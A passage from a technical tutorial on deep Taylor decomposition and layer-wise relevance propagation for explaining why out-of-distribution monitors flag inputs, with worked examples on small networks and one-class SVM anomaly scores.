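# Deep Taylor decomposition of anomaly scores: explaining why a monitor flagged an input as out-of-distribution

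## Out-of-distribution alarms and what it means to explain one

A machine-learning model tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training data. On other inputs, its output may be unreliable even when its confidence is high. Engineers therefore pair many deployed models with a monitor, a component that checks each input and raises an alarm when the input looks out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Most monitors reduce their evidence to one number, the anomaly score $o(x)$, which grows as the input $x$ becomes less like the training data.

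Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) divides the anomaly score among the input's variables, such as an image's pixels, to show which ones contributed most to the alarm. The method began as a way to explain neural network predictions. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) extended it to anomaly detection in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*.

### From input to alarm

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor simple enough to follow by hand. It checks the inputs to a small neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's landing approach. They measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They then fitted a distribution to each property and set cutoffs for its extreme values, for instance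 at the 1% quantile. The monitor measures the same four properties in each new image and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme.

Suppose the alarm goes off on a pale image with few edges. If the lens misted over, the image is worthless and the engineer can discard it. If the aircraft flew through real fog and will do so again, the image belongs in the next training set. If somebody tampered with the camera feed, both responses are wrong, because the engineer needs to act against a threat. Kauffmann and colleagues describe much the same choice, in which an operator may judge the data point benign and add it to the dataset, or take action. In security work, the threat is the normal case. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that takes unfamiliar recordings out of automatic processing, after which a human may review them or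 the operator may reject them as a matter of policy.

The engineer cannot tell from the score which situation this is. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the usual alarm rule as $o(x) \geq \tau$, with $\tau$ the threshold, and show how much information it discards. They took detectors built on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted the scores of several kinds of abnormal input. Each kind scored well away from the normal inputs, but their scores overlapped heavily with one another. They also prove that different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores, in which case no test on the score alone can separate them. They replace the single score with a vector of statistics, whereas an attribution keeps the score and breaks it down.

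The choice of threshold depends on how many alarms people can handle and how much harm false alarms do. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraud analysts who can handle only $k$ alarms a day, so that only the $k$ highest scores matter. A card company that freezes accounts automatically will instead want to cap the false-alarm rate, because each false alarm angers a customer. One way to do this is to rank the new score against the scores of normal inputs held back from training. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) summarises the guarantee this procedure provides. With 999 held-back images and a target of 1%, the monitor flags a new image only if at most nine of them score at least as high. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 1% on average, provided that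 new normal inputs come from the same source as the held-back ones.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal input above a randomly chosen normal one, and scoring at random gives 50%.

### What the score compares the input with

Scores differ mainly in what stands in for "normal". Four families cover most of them:

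- Stored normal points. The score is a distance from the input to training examples $u_j$, in the simplest form $o(x) = \min_j \|x - u_j\|$. Nearest-neighbour detectors work this way. So, in a smoothed form, does the one-class SVM, a detector trained only on normal data that scores an input by weighted similarity to selected training points, the support vectors.
- A reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. After training on normal data alone it should rebuild abnormal inputs badly, so the score is the error $\|x - r(x)\|^2$, where $r(x)$ is the rebuilt version.
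- Class means in a network's feature space. Let $z$ be the activations in a late layer of the deployed classifier, $\mu_c$ their mean for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance within classes. The Mahalanobis score is $\min_c (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$, the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with directions in which normal data vary a lot counting for less.
- The classifier's own confidence. If the highest class probability is low, the score is high: $1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)$. A common variant, the energy score, is $-\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$, where the $f_c$ are the raw class outputs before they become probabilities.

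A stored training point, a support vector, a class mean and a reconstruction all do the same job, and "template" will serve as the common word for them. Confidence scores have no template, which will matter when it comes to dividing them up. (There are also density models, which score an input by $-\log p(x)$. The runway monitor, with its four fitted distributions, is a very crude relative.)

These scores measure different things, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that two of the families measure the wrong thing. Feature-space scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. An out-of-distribution input may still produce ordinary features and a confident label. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and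 trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed features that tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Dario and colleagues go further and do not count such detectors as OOD monitors, because either an unusual input or the model's unusual reaction to an ordinary one could trigger an alarm.

An attribution inherits this. If the score measures doubt about the label, then the attribution, however good, divides up doubt about the label.

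### Dividing a score among variables

The relevance $R_i$ of variable $i$ is the part of the score that a method assigns to that variable. The attribution is the set of all the relevances, and a heatmap can display it when the input is an image. An attribution satisfies conservation if its relevances add up to the score, $\sum_i R_i = o(x)$.

For some scores there is nothing to argue about. Kauffmann and colleagues use as a baseline a normal distribution whose variables are independent. Up to a constant that belongs to no variable, its score is a plain sum:

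$$o(x) = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of variable $i$ in the training data. Suppose the runway monitor uses this score instead of its four separate checks, and an image's edge amount is 3 standard deviations below the mean, its brightness 2 above, and its saturation and entropy each 1 below. The terms are 4.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 7.5. With a threshold of 6, the alarm sounds, and edges account for 60% of the score. The score can be split this way because each term contains only one variable, so returning the edge amount to its mean lowers the score by 4.5 regardless of the other three values.

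Most monitors, including the real one, don't work that way. The real one raises an alarm if any property is extreme. When brightness and edge amount are both extreme, returning only one of them to normal leaves the alarm on, so an engineer who tests one property at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the alarm.

Distances to stored points have the opposite problem, because the effects of changing each variable separately can add up to more than the score. Suppose the variables are brightness and edge amount, on a common scale, and there are two templates, dark images with few edges at $(0,0)$ and bright images with many edges at $(4,4)$. The score is the squared distance to the nearer template. A bright image with few edges, at $(4,0)$, is at squared distance 16 from both, so its score is 16. Lowering the brightness to 0 reduces the score to zero, and so does raising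 the edge amount to 4 instead. Each variable therefore seems to account for all 16, which gives a total of 32, twice the score. The image differs from the dark template only in brightness and from the bright template only in edge amount. It is anomalous because of the combination of the two values, which can't be attributed to either variable alone.

Conservation rules out 16 and 16, but it permits 8 and 8, 16 and 0, or 1 and 15. In the plain sum above, even a method that wrongly assigned all 7.5 to saturation would conserve the total. Any method for nonlinear scores therefore needs another principle for splitting the score, and DTD bases its split on Taylor expansions around a chosen reference point at each unit of a network.

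### Faithful, correct, and neither

An operator with a heatmap on the screen can easily run together three questions:

- Did the score depend on these variables? An attribution that reports this correctly is faithful, whether or not the score was right to depend on them.
- Are these variables really abnormal? An attribution that points to the abnormal variables is correct. That takes a faithful attribution and a sound score as well.
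- Will the deployed model err because of them?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) observes that explainability research conflates the first two, and cites a list of desirable properties in which the "correctness" of an explanation means its faithfulness. People can also confuse faithfulness with plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates these, since an explanation can persuade people and still misrepresent how the output came about. For example, a heatmap that highlights a visible scratch is very persuasive, whether or not the scratch raised the anomaly score.

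In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) measured both the faithfulness and the correctness of explanations. They trained autoencoders on the sound of a wood planer and applied six explanation methods to the alarms. For correctness, they compared the highlighted moments with intervals that experts had marked in 46 abnormal recordings. For faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted parts with the autoencoder's reconstruction, a stand-in for normal sound, and measured how far the anomaly score fell. The two measures ranked the methods differently. A gradient-based saliency map agreed best with the experts, with an F-score of 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement), while the plain map of reconstruction errors was the most faithful. However, the measures are not fully separate, because one version of the faithfulness test replaces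 only segments that overlap the experts' marks. There is also no single agreed test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different working definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

An alarm also does not mean that the model will err. By a strict standard, the runway detector made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The monitor flagged 19.1% of the images: 4.1% where the detector was wrong and 15.0% where it was right. A flagged image therefore had about a 21% chance of containing an error, hardly more than an image picked at random. In heavy artificial fog, the monitor rightly flagged nearly 95% of the images as abnormal, but the detector still handled most of those correctly.

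A better monitor would not close the gap between out-of-distribution inputs and classifier errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect monitor by giving it the true labels, normal or abnormal. Even when the abnormal images came from classes the classifier had never learned, and so could not get right, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also fail on normal inputs. With blurred or brightened images, it also rejected many correct predictions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied skin-lesion classifiers on photographs with ink marks on the skin. Across ink colours, the damage to the classifier's accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well a Mahalanobis monitor detected the ink ($r = 0.39$).

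The three answers can differ for a single heatmap. Ruff and colleagues trained a stored-points detector on photographs of wood, where it reached an AUROC of 94.7%. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of backward rules that includes DTD, to compute a heatmap for a board with a liquid stain. The heatmap marked the grain of the wood and largely passed over the stain. It seems to explain the score correctly, because when they made the detector less sensitive to the grain, its AUROC fell to 87%, so a good part of its performance had depended on the grain. But it is wrong about the board, whose grain has no fault. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) documents such right answers from the wrong features, usually called *Clever Hans* effects, in every detector it covers. If the factory also ran a model that measured each board's width from the same photograph,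 the grain would give that model no reason to fail. An engineer who reads the heatmap as a finding about the detector will learn that the detector needs repair, but an inspector who reads it as a finding about the board will look for a fault in the grain.

DTD uses only the score function and one input, so it has no information about which variables are truly abnormal or whether the deployed model's output is right. On its own, it can at most provide attributions that are faithful to the score. Whether those attributions identify the truly abnormal variables also depends on the score, and predicting model error requires other evidence. It remains unclear whether DTD's attributions are faithful, and whether they stay faithful when an input has thousands of variables or an adversary has chosen it.

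## How deep Taylor decomposition divides a network's output among its inputs

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function, near some chosen point, with a linear one, in which each term again contains only one variable. If $\tilde x$ is a root point of the function $f$, so that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the expansion is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i)}_{R_i} + \varepsilon$$

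The relevance $R_i$ is large if variable $i$ is far from its value at the root and $f$ is sensitive to that variable at the root. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the higher-order terms. Most of these involve several variables, and the method does not divide them among the inputs, so the relevances add up to $f(x)$ only if $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

The root $\tilde x$ is the only free choice. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the example of a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph $x$, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred, since $x - \tilde x$ then contains the building and little else. More formally, they look for the root nearest to $x$. For an anomaly score, that would be the nearest input with a score of zero, which is roughly the same input with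 its abnormality removed.

### Why a single expansion fails on a deep network

In general, only an iterative search can find the nearest root. Each step requires another evaluation of the network and its gradient, and the search may fail because the problem is non-convex. Montavon and colleagues tried this search on a network with one hidden layer that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. They accepted as a root any point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value, but a large fraction of the output was still not attributed to the pixels.

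Later work by the same group, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), points out that the gradient of a very deep network locally resembles white noise. An explanation built on a single gradient is therefore noisy too. When they fed the image classifier VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself.

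The other reason is that a nearby root may be an adversarial example, an input that looks the same as $x$ but produces a very different output. VGG-16 takes images of 50,176 pixels, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The difference $x - \tilde x$ is then too faint to explain the output to a person.

Even without depth, a product of two variables is hard to explain with a first-order Taylor expansion. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, gives the example $f = x_1 x_2$. Near the origin, the two variables affect the output only jointly, and the first-order terms don't capture this joint effect.

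### One expansion per unit

DTD avoids the search by expanding each unit of the network separately. The usual unit, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance is $f(x)$, and works back. Suppose unit $j$ has received relevance $R_j$ from the layer above, and suppose that $R_j = a_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is a constant. The relevance is then as simple a function of the inputs as the activation $a_j$ is. An inactive unit has no relevance to pass on. For an active unit, the method moves from $x$ in a straight line, $\tilde x = x - t v$, until the unit's sum reaches zero. That happens at $t = a_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. Putting this root into the Taylor formula gives the relevance that input $i$ receives from unit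 $j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j w_{ij} (x_i - \tilde x_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

The shares add up to one, so the unit passes on exactly the relevance it received. The Taylor expansion has no remainder because the unit is linear between $x$ and the root. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. If every layer conserves relevance in this way, the pixels' relevance scores add up to the network's output.

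The only remaining choice is the search direction $v$, and each choice produces a propagation rule. If the inputs can take any value, the shortest path to a root is along the gradient, $v_i = w_{ij}$. Input $i$'s share of $R_j$ is then $w_{ij}^2 / \sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2$, which is the $w^2$-rule. These shares don't depend on the input values, which affect the result only through $R_j$.

Inside a network, however, the inputs to a layer are usually the outputs of other ReLUs and cannot be negative, so the shortest way may end at an impossible point. The $z^+$-rule shrinks only the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others alone: $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$, and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. At the far end of this path, the unit's sum contains only negative or zero terms, provided that the bias is not positive, so the path must cross a root on the way. With $w_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of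 the weight, the share is

$$\frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}$$

Inputs that held the unit down receive nothing. (Where a trained network does have positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat them as extra inputs that absorb some relevance.)

Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, added the $\gamma$-rule, which favours positive contributions without discarding negative ones. At $\gamma = 0$ it divides relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the $z^+$-rule. The older $\epsilon$-rule also starts from $x_i w_{ij}$ but adds a small constant to the denominator, which amounts to expanding around a point short of the root. This deliberately gives up some conservation of relevance. With no bias and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a unit with activation 10 passes on 99% of its relevance, while a unit with activation 0.1 passes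 on half, so weakly active units fade from the heatmap.

| Rule | Input $i$'s share is proportional to | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w_{ij}^2$ | First layer, inputs without bounds |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$ | $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ | First layer, pixels between $l_i$ and $h_i$ |
| $z^+$ | $x_i w_{ij}^+$ | Hidden ReLU layers |
| $\gamma$ | $x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)$ | Lower convolutional layers |
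| $\epsilon$ | $x_i w_{ij}$, with $\epsilon$ added to the denominator | Upper, fully connected layers |

The placement is partly practical experience. Samek, Arras and colleagues reason that a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, is so nonlinear that nobody can reliably separate each pixel's positive effect from its negative one. A rule that favours positive contributions spreads relevance over the whole feature instead. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest the $z^+$-rule in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to tune. They also report exceptions, such as a text classifier on which the $\epsilon$-rule worked well. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that the user should justify. (Distances and soft minimums, which many anomaly scores contain, need rules of their own.)

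### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and two units whose outputs the network adds:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 5, \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + x_2) = 2$$

The output, 7, is the sum of two units' activations, 5 and 2. This sum's only root without negative activations is where both are zero, so each unit's relevance equals its activation.

Under the $w^2$-rule, the first unit has squared weights 9 and 1, so it gives nine tenths of its 5 to $x_1$ and one tenth to $x_2$. The second unit has squared weights 1 and 1, so it divides its 2 evenly. Under the $z^+$-rule, the first unit's positive contributions are $3 \times 1$ and $1 \times 3$, so it divides its 5 evenly. The second unit's only positive weight is on $x_2$, so it gives all of its 2 to $x_2$.

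| | Relevance | $w^2$: to $x_1$ | $w^2$: to $x_2$ | $z^+$: to $x_1$ | $z^+$: to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Both attributions add up to 7, but they disagree about which input mattered more because the two rules expand around different roots, which are points where a unit's sum is zero. For the first unit, the $w^2$-rule uses the root $(-0.5,\ 2.5)$ and the $z^+$-rule uses $(\tfrac16,\ \tfrac12)$. If the inputs cannot be negative, the first root is impossible and the $z^+$ attribution is better founded. The $w^2$-rule has the advantage of a nearer root when the inputs can take any value.

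Knowing the input domain therefore narrows the choice but still leaves more than one option. The $\gamma$-rule with $\gamma = 1$ also uses admissible roots here, and gives 2.1 and 4.9. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory constrains the roots so little that it can justify almost any explanation.

### The assumption that lets the procedure repeat

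The derivation supposed that a unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. At the output this is true, with a constant of 1. One layer further down, the $z^+$-rule gives

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j}_{c_i}$$

This again has the form of an activation times a factor. But $c_i$ is not constant, since $x_i$ also appears in the denominators and affects every $R_j$. DTD treats it as constant anyway and expands the next layer down in the same way. Samek, Arras and colleagues justify this for the $\gamma$-rule by arguing that two nested sums dilute the influence of any single activation on the factor.

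The small network illustrates the size of the error. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the outputs of ReLUs further down. Under the $z^+$-rule their factors are $2.5/1 = 2.5$ and $4.5/3 = 1.5$. If $x_1$ rises by 10%, the factors become 2.52 and 1.47, a change of less than 2%. However, the expansion requires the factor to stay constant all the way to the root, where $x_1$ is zero. With $x_2$ unchanged, the first factor would be 2.0 there, which is 20% lower. With only two units, a change in one is diluted very little by the other, so the factors may vary less in a wide layer. They would be exactly constant if every unit above were active and had no bias and no negative weights, because the numerators and denominators would then cancel.

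As a more careful alternative to the constant-factor shortcut, Montavon and colleagues trained a small extra model to predict each unit's relevance from the layer below, and decomposed that model instead. On the digit task, with a deeper network, its heatmaps were about as good as the shortcut's, and it conserved relevance only up to its fitting error. The shortcut needs no training, and they used it with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule for the pixels and the $z^+$-rule above to explain CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two image classifiers for which root searches required too much computation.

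Conservation cannot expose a bad approximation here, because the shares add up to one whatever the factors do.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient methods

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a few months before DTD. They required each layer to conserve relevance, but many propagation rules do that, and the choice among them was mostly heuristic. DTD later provided a derivation for some of these rules, including the $z^+$-rule. That rule is one setting of the $\alpha\beta$-rule from the 2015 paper, which weighs positive and negative contributions separately. The other settings have no such derivation.

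Montavon and colleagues compared heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They found that deep Taylor decomposition was more consistent across networks, whereas LRP needed different parameters for each one. But LRP produced sharper heatmaps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image.

A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output at $x$ itself. In the small network both derivatives are 2, so the relevances are 2 and 6. They add up to 8 instead of 7 because the method leaves out the bias of −1.

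Integrated gradients is a method that averages the derivative along a path from a reference point to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde x + t (x - \tilde x)\big)\, dt$$

If the reference point is a root of $f$, the relevances add up to $f(x)$. With $(0,0)$ as the reference point, the small network's two inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and 5.5. The first unit is inactive for the first sixth of the path from $(0,0)$ to the input, which corrects for the bias.

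Samek, Montavon and colleagues show that on ReLU networks without biases, integrated gradients from zero gives the same attribution as gradient × input, as does LRP if every layer divides relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$. In practice, DTD therefore adds the other rules, which use nearer roots and favor positive contributions. These rules are also fast to compute, since LRP needs only one backward pass. On VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations a second, against 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

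### Software and transformers in 2025 and 2026

LRP is fast, but it needs a rule for every kind of layer. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe Zennit, a PyTorch library, as the most flexible and up-to-date implementation. They consider two other libraries, Captum and iNNvestigate, harder to customise. Their own system, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 computation steps in 15 architectures, including speech and state-space models, without model-specific code.

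The problem of products also arises in transformers, the architecture of large language models, because an attention layer computes both weights and values from its input and multiplies them. A ReLU layer instead multiplies its input by fixed weights. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension with rules derived from DTD, assigns half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. It also has a rule for the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one.

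LXT, the library that implements AttnLRP, supports the LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT and GPT-2 language models, as well as vision transformers. According to its documentation, attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. LXT's efficient version computes gradient × input with a modified backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to trace the failures of large language models, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model is running.

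An even split is a doubtful way to divide relevance between the factors of a product. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, multiply a signal by a gate that lets it through or blocks it. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that giving all the relevance to the signal worked clearly better in LSTMs than dividing it equally between signal and gate. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You, Zeng and colleagues, proves that AttnLRP's product rules violate implementation invariance, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different attributions. The paper also revisits a variant that sends relevance only through the values and bypasses the softmax, much as the LSTM rule bypasses the gate.

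## Decomposing scores based on distance to normal data

Relevance needs layers to pass through, and a one-class SVM has none. Its output is a single formula, the weighted similarity of the input $x$ to the support vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$:

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The exponential is the Gaussian kernel, which turns a distance into a similarity. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Training determines the weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to one. The monitor flags $x$ when $g(x)$ is too small.

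Kauffmann and colleagues begin by rewriting this formula as a network that computes the same thing. In the 2020 journal version, they call this step "neuralization" and the whole method OC-DTD. Samek and colleagues mention the option of training a surrogate network to imitate the detector, but any explanation would then describe the surrogate rather than the detector. Rewriting the formula needs no training, and no data beyond the support vectors. However, one formula can correspond to many networks, so Kauffmann and colleagues needed a reason to prefer one of them.

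### Near any template, far from every template

Suppose the templates are photographs of airplanes. A new photograph is normal if it is close to any of them. To decide this, a network measures the photograph's similarity to each template and keeps the largest value. Image classifiers have a similar structure, alternating layers of detectors with layers that take a maximum.

Finding abnormal photographs in the same way would require a template for every possible photograph without an airplane, which is infeasible. It is much easier to check that the new photograph is far from every airplane. A network can do this by measuring distances instead of similarities and keeping the smallest, because if the smallest distance is large, all the others are too.

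The formula for $g(x)$ has the structure of the normality decision, because the largest terms dominate a sum of similarities, making it behave like a soft maximum. To explain an alarm, Kauffmann and colleagues want a formula that computes distances and then takes their soft minimum.

They also want a score whose size means something. The output of a one-class SVM ranks inputs from most to least abnormal, but it doesn't express how abnormal any one of them is. They therefore set two conditions on a measure of outlierness $o(x)$:

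1. It is never negative.
2. Far from the data, it grows like a power of the distance. For some $q \geq 1$ and $c > 0$, the ratio $o(tx)/\|tx\|^q$ approaches $c$ as $t$ grows.

The similarity $g(x)$ fails the growth condition because it shrinks to zero away from the data. Using $1 - g(x)$ instead doesn't help, because it levels off at 1. With a single template, $g$ is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at a distance of 5 bandwidths and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at 10 bandwidths, so $1 - g$ is practically 1 at both distances. The negative logarithm $-\log g(x)$ separates them, with values of 12.5 and 50.

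Kauffmann and colleagues therefore use $o(x) = -\log g(x)$. This score is never negative, because the similarities are at most 1 and the weights sum to 1, so $g(x) \leq 1$. It also grows at the required rate. Far from the templates, the distances to them are all nearly the same, so $g(tx)$ behaves like $\exp(-\|tx\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the ratio $o(tx)/\|tx\|^q$ approaches $1/2\sigma^2$ with $q = 2$. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which inputs are flagged, provided the threshold changes with it, because $-\log g$ rises whenever $g$ falls.

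The growth condition requires $c$ to be the same in every direction, which excludes the negative log-likelihood of a general normal distribution and any Mahalanobis-type score. Kauffmann and colleagues exclude these deliberately, arguing that a covariance learned from the data overrides the natural metric of the input space.

This condition is reasonable for pixels, which share a scale. It is harder to accept for a table of medical measurements, where distances depend on the choice of units. Recording one length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared differences by 10,000. Ruff and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on six thyroid measurements per patient and got a validation AUROC of 83.9%. This rose to 98.6% after they rescaled each measurement by its median and interquartile range and chose the bandwidth again. So the condition only makes sense for variables on comparable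 scales. Once each variable is divided by its standard deviation, even the normal distribution with independent variables satisfies it, apart from the additive constant.

### The detector as a two-layer network

Write $d_j = \|x - u_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ for the scaled squared distance to template $j$. Each term of $g(x)$ is then $\alpha_j e^{-d_j}$, which equals $e^{-(d_j - \log \alpha_j)}$. The score is therefore the output of two layers:

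$$h_j = d_j - \log \alpha_j \qquad \text{(distances)}$$

$$o = -\log \sum_{j} \exp(-h_j) \qquad \text{(soft minimum)}$$

Kauffmann and colleagues call $h_j$ an effective distance. A template with a small weight has a large $-\log\alpha_j$, so it counts as further away than it is.

The soft minimum never exceeds its smallest argument. If one argument is much smaller than the rest, the soft minimum is nearly equal to it, so 5.82 and 9.82 give 5.80. If two are tied for smallest, the soft minimum is about $\log 2$ lower than either, so 5 and 5 give 4.31. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the gaps between the distances grow and the soft minimum turns into an ordinary minimum, which is the nearest-neighbour score.

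### From the score to the templates

DTD now needs a root for the soft minimum, meaning a set of effective distances for which the output is zero. Subtracting the same number from every $h_j$ lowers the output by exactly that number, so subtracting $o$ from all of them leads to a root:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j - o$$

The derivative of the soft minimum with respect to $h_j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(-h_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(-h_{j'})}$$

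This derivative stays the same all the way to the root, because the subtracted constant cancels from the numerator and the denominator. The function is linear along this path, so the Taylor expansion has no remainder and template $j$ receives

$$R_j = p_j \, (h_j - \tilde h_j) = p_j \, o$$

The $p_j$ add up to one, so this step conserves the score exactly. Each $p_j$ equals $\alpha_j e^{-d_j} / g(x)$, the share of the input's total similarity that comes from template $j$, so near templates receive most of the relevance and distant ones almost none.

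DTD allows a root in the space of distances that does not correspond to any possible input. For example, a template with weight 0.5 has $h_j = d_j + 0.69$, so $h_j$ is at least 0.69 for any real input, but its value at the root may well be lower.

### From the templates to the variables

Each $R_j$ is now a function of the input, and the next step has to divide it among the variables. Written out, $R_j = p_j d_j + p_j(o - d_j)$. Kauffmann and colleagues treat $p_j$ and the difference $o - d_j$ as constants, which leaves

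$$R_j = C_j \|x - u_j\|^2 + D_j, \qquad C_j = \frac{p_j}{2\sigma^2}, \quad D_j = p_j (o - d_j)$$

This is a bowl centred on the template, with a minimum value of $D_j$. They justify the approximation in two ways. If template $j$ dominates, $p_j$ is close to 1 and $o$ is close to $h_j$, so neither constant can vary much. Both are also exactly constant if every effective distance changes by the same amount, as on the path to the root above.

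An ordinary first-order expansion at the template would yield nothing, because the bowl is flat at its lowest point. Kauffmann and colleagues use integrated gradients instead, which has an exact solution here. Along a straight line from the template to $x$, the variables accumulate relevance in proportion to their squared differences, so variable $i$ receives the share

$$\frac{(x_i - u_{ij})^2}{\|x - u_j\|^2}$$

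*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* derives the same squared differences from a second-order Taylor expansion at the template. This works because a squared distance has no terms that mix variables.

How much there is to share out depends on the height of the bowl's lowest point. If $D_j$ is negative, the bowl crosses zero somewhere between the template and $x$. Integration can start at that root, and all of $R_j$ reaches the variables. If $D_j$ is positive, the bowl has no root. Integration then starts at the template itself, and the amount $D_j$ goes to no variable. A single expression covers both cases, because removing $D_j$ from $R_j$ leaves $p_j d_j$:

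$$R_j - \max(0, D_j) = p_j \min(o, d_j)$$

The complete procedure for a Gaussian kernel is short:

1. Compute $d_j = \|x - u_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ for every template.
2. Compute $h_j = d_j - \log \alpha_j$, the score $o = -\log \sum_j \exp(-h_j)$ and the shares $p_j$.
3. Give each template the amount $\Delta_j = p_j \min(o, d_j)$.
4. Divide each $\Delta_j$ among the variables and add up the results:

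$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{ij})^2}{\|x - u_j\|^2} \, \Delta_j$$

The first two steps are the ones that compute the score anyway, so the explanation adds little work. (For large images, Kauffmann and colleagues run the procedure on small patches and add up the patch scores.)

Every term in the last formula is zero or positive, so the method cannot show that a variable made the input look more normal. A variable that matches the nearby templates gets no relevance.

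### An example with three variables

Suppose there are two templates, $(0,0,0)$ and $(4,0,0)$, each with weight 0.5, that $\sigma = 1$, and that the input is $(1, 3, 0.5)$. The input differs from the nearer template mostly in its second variable.

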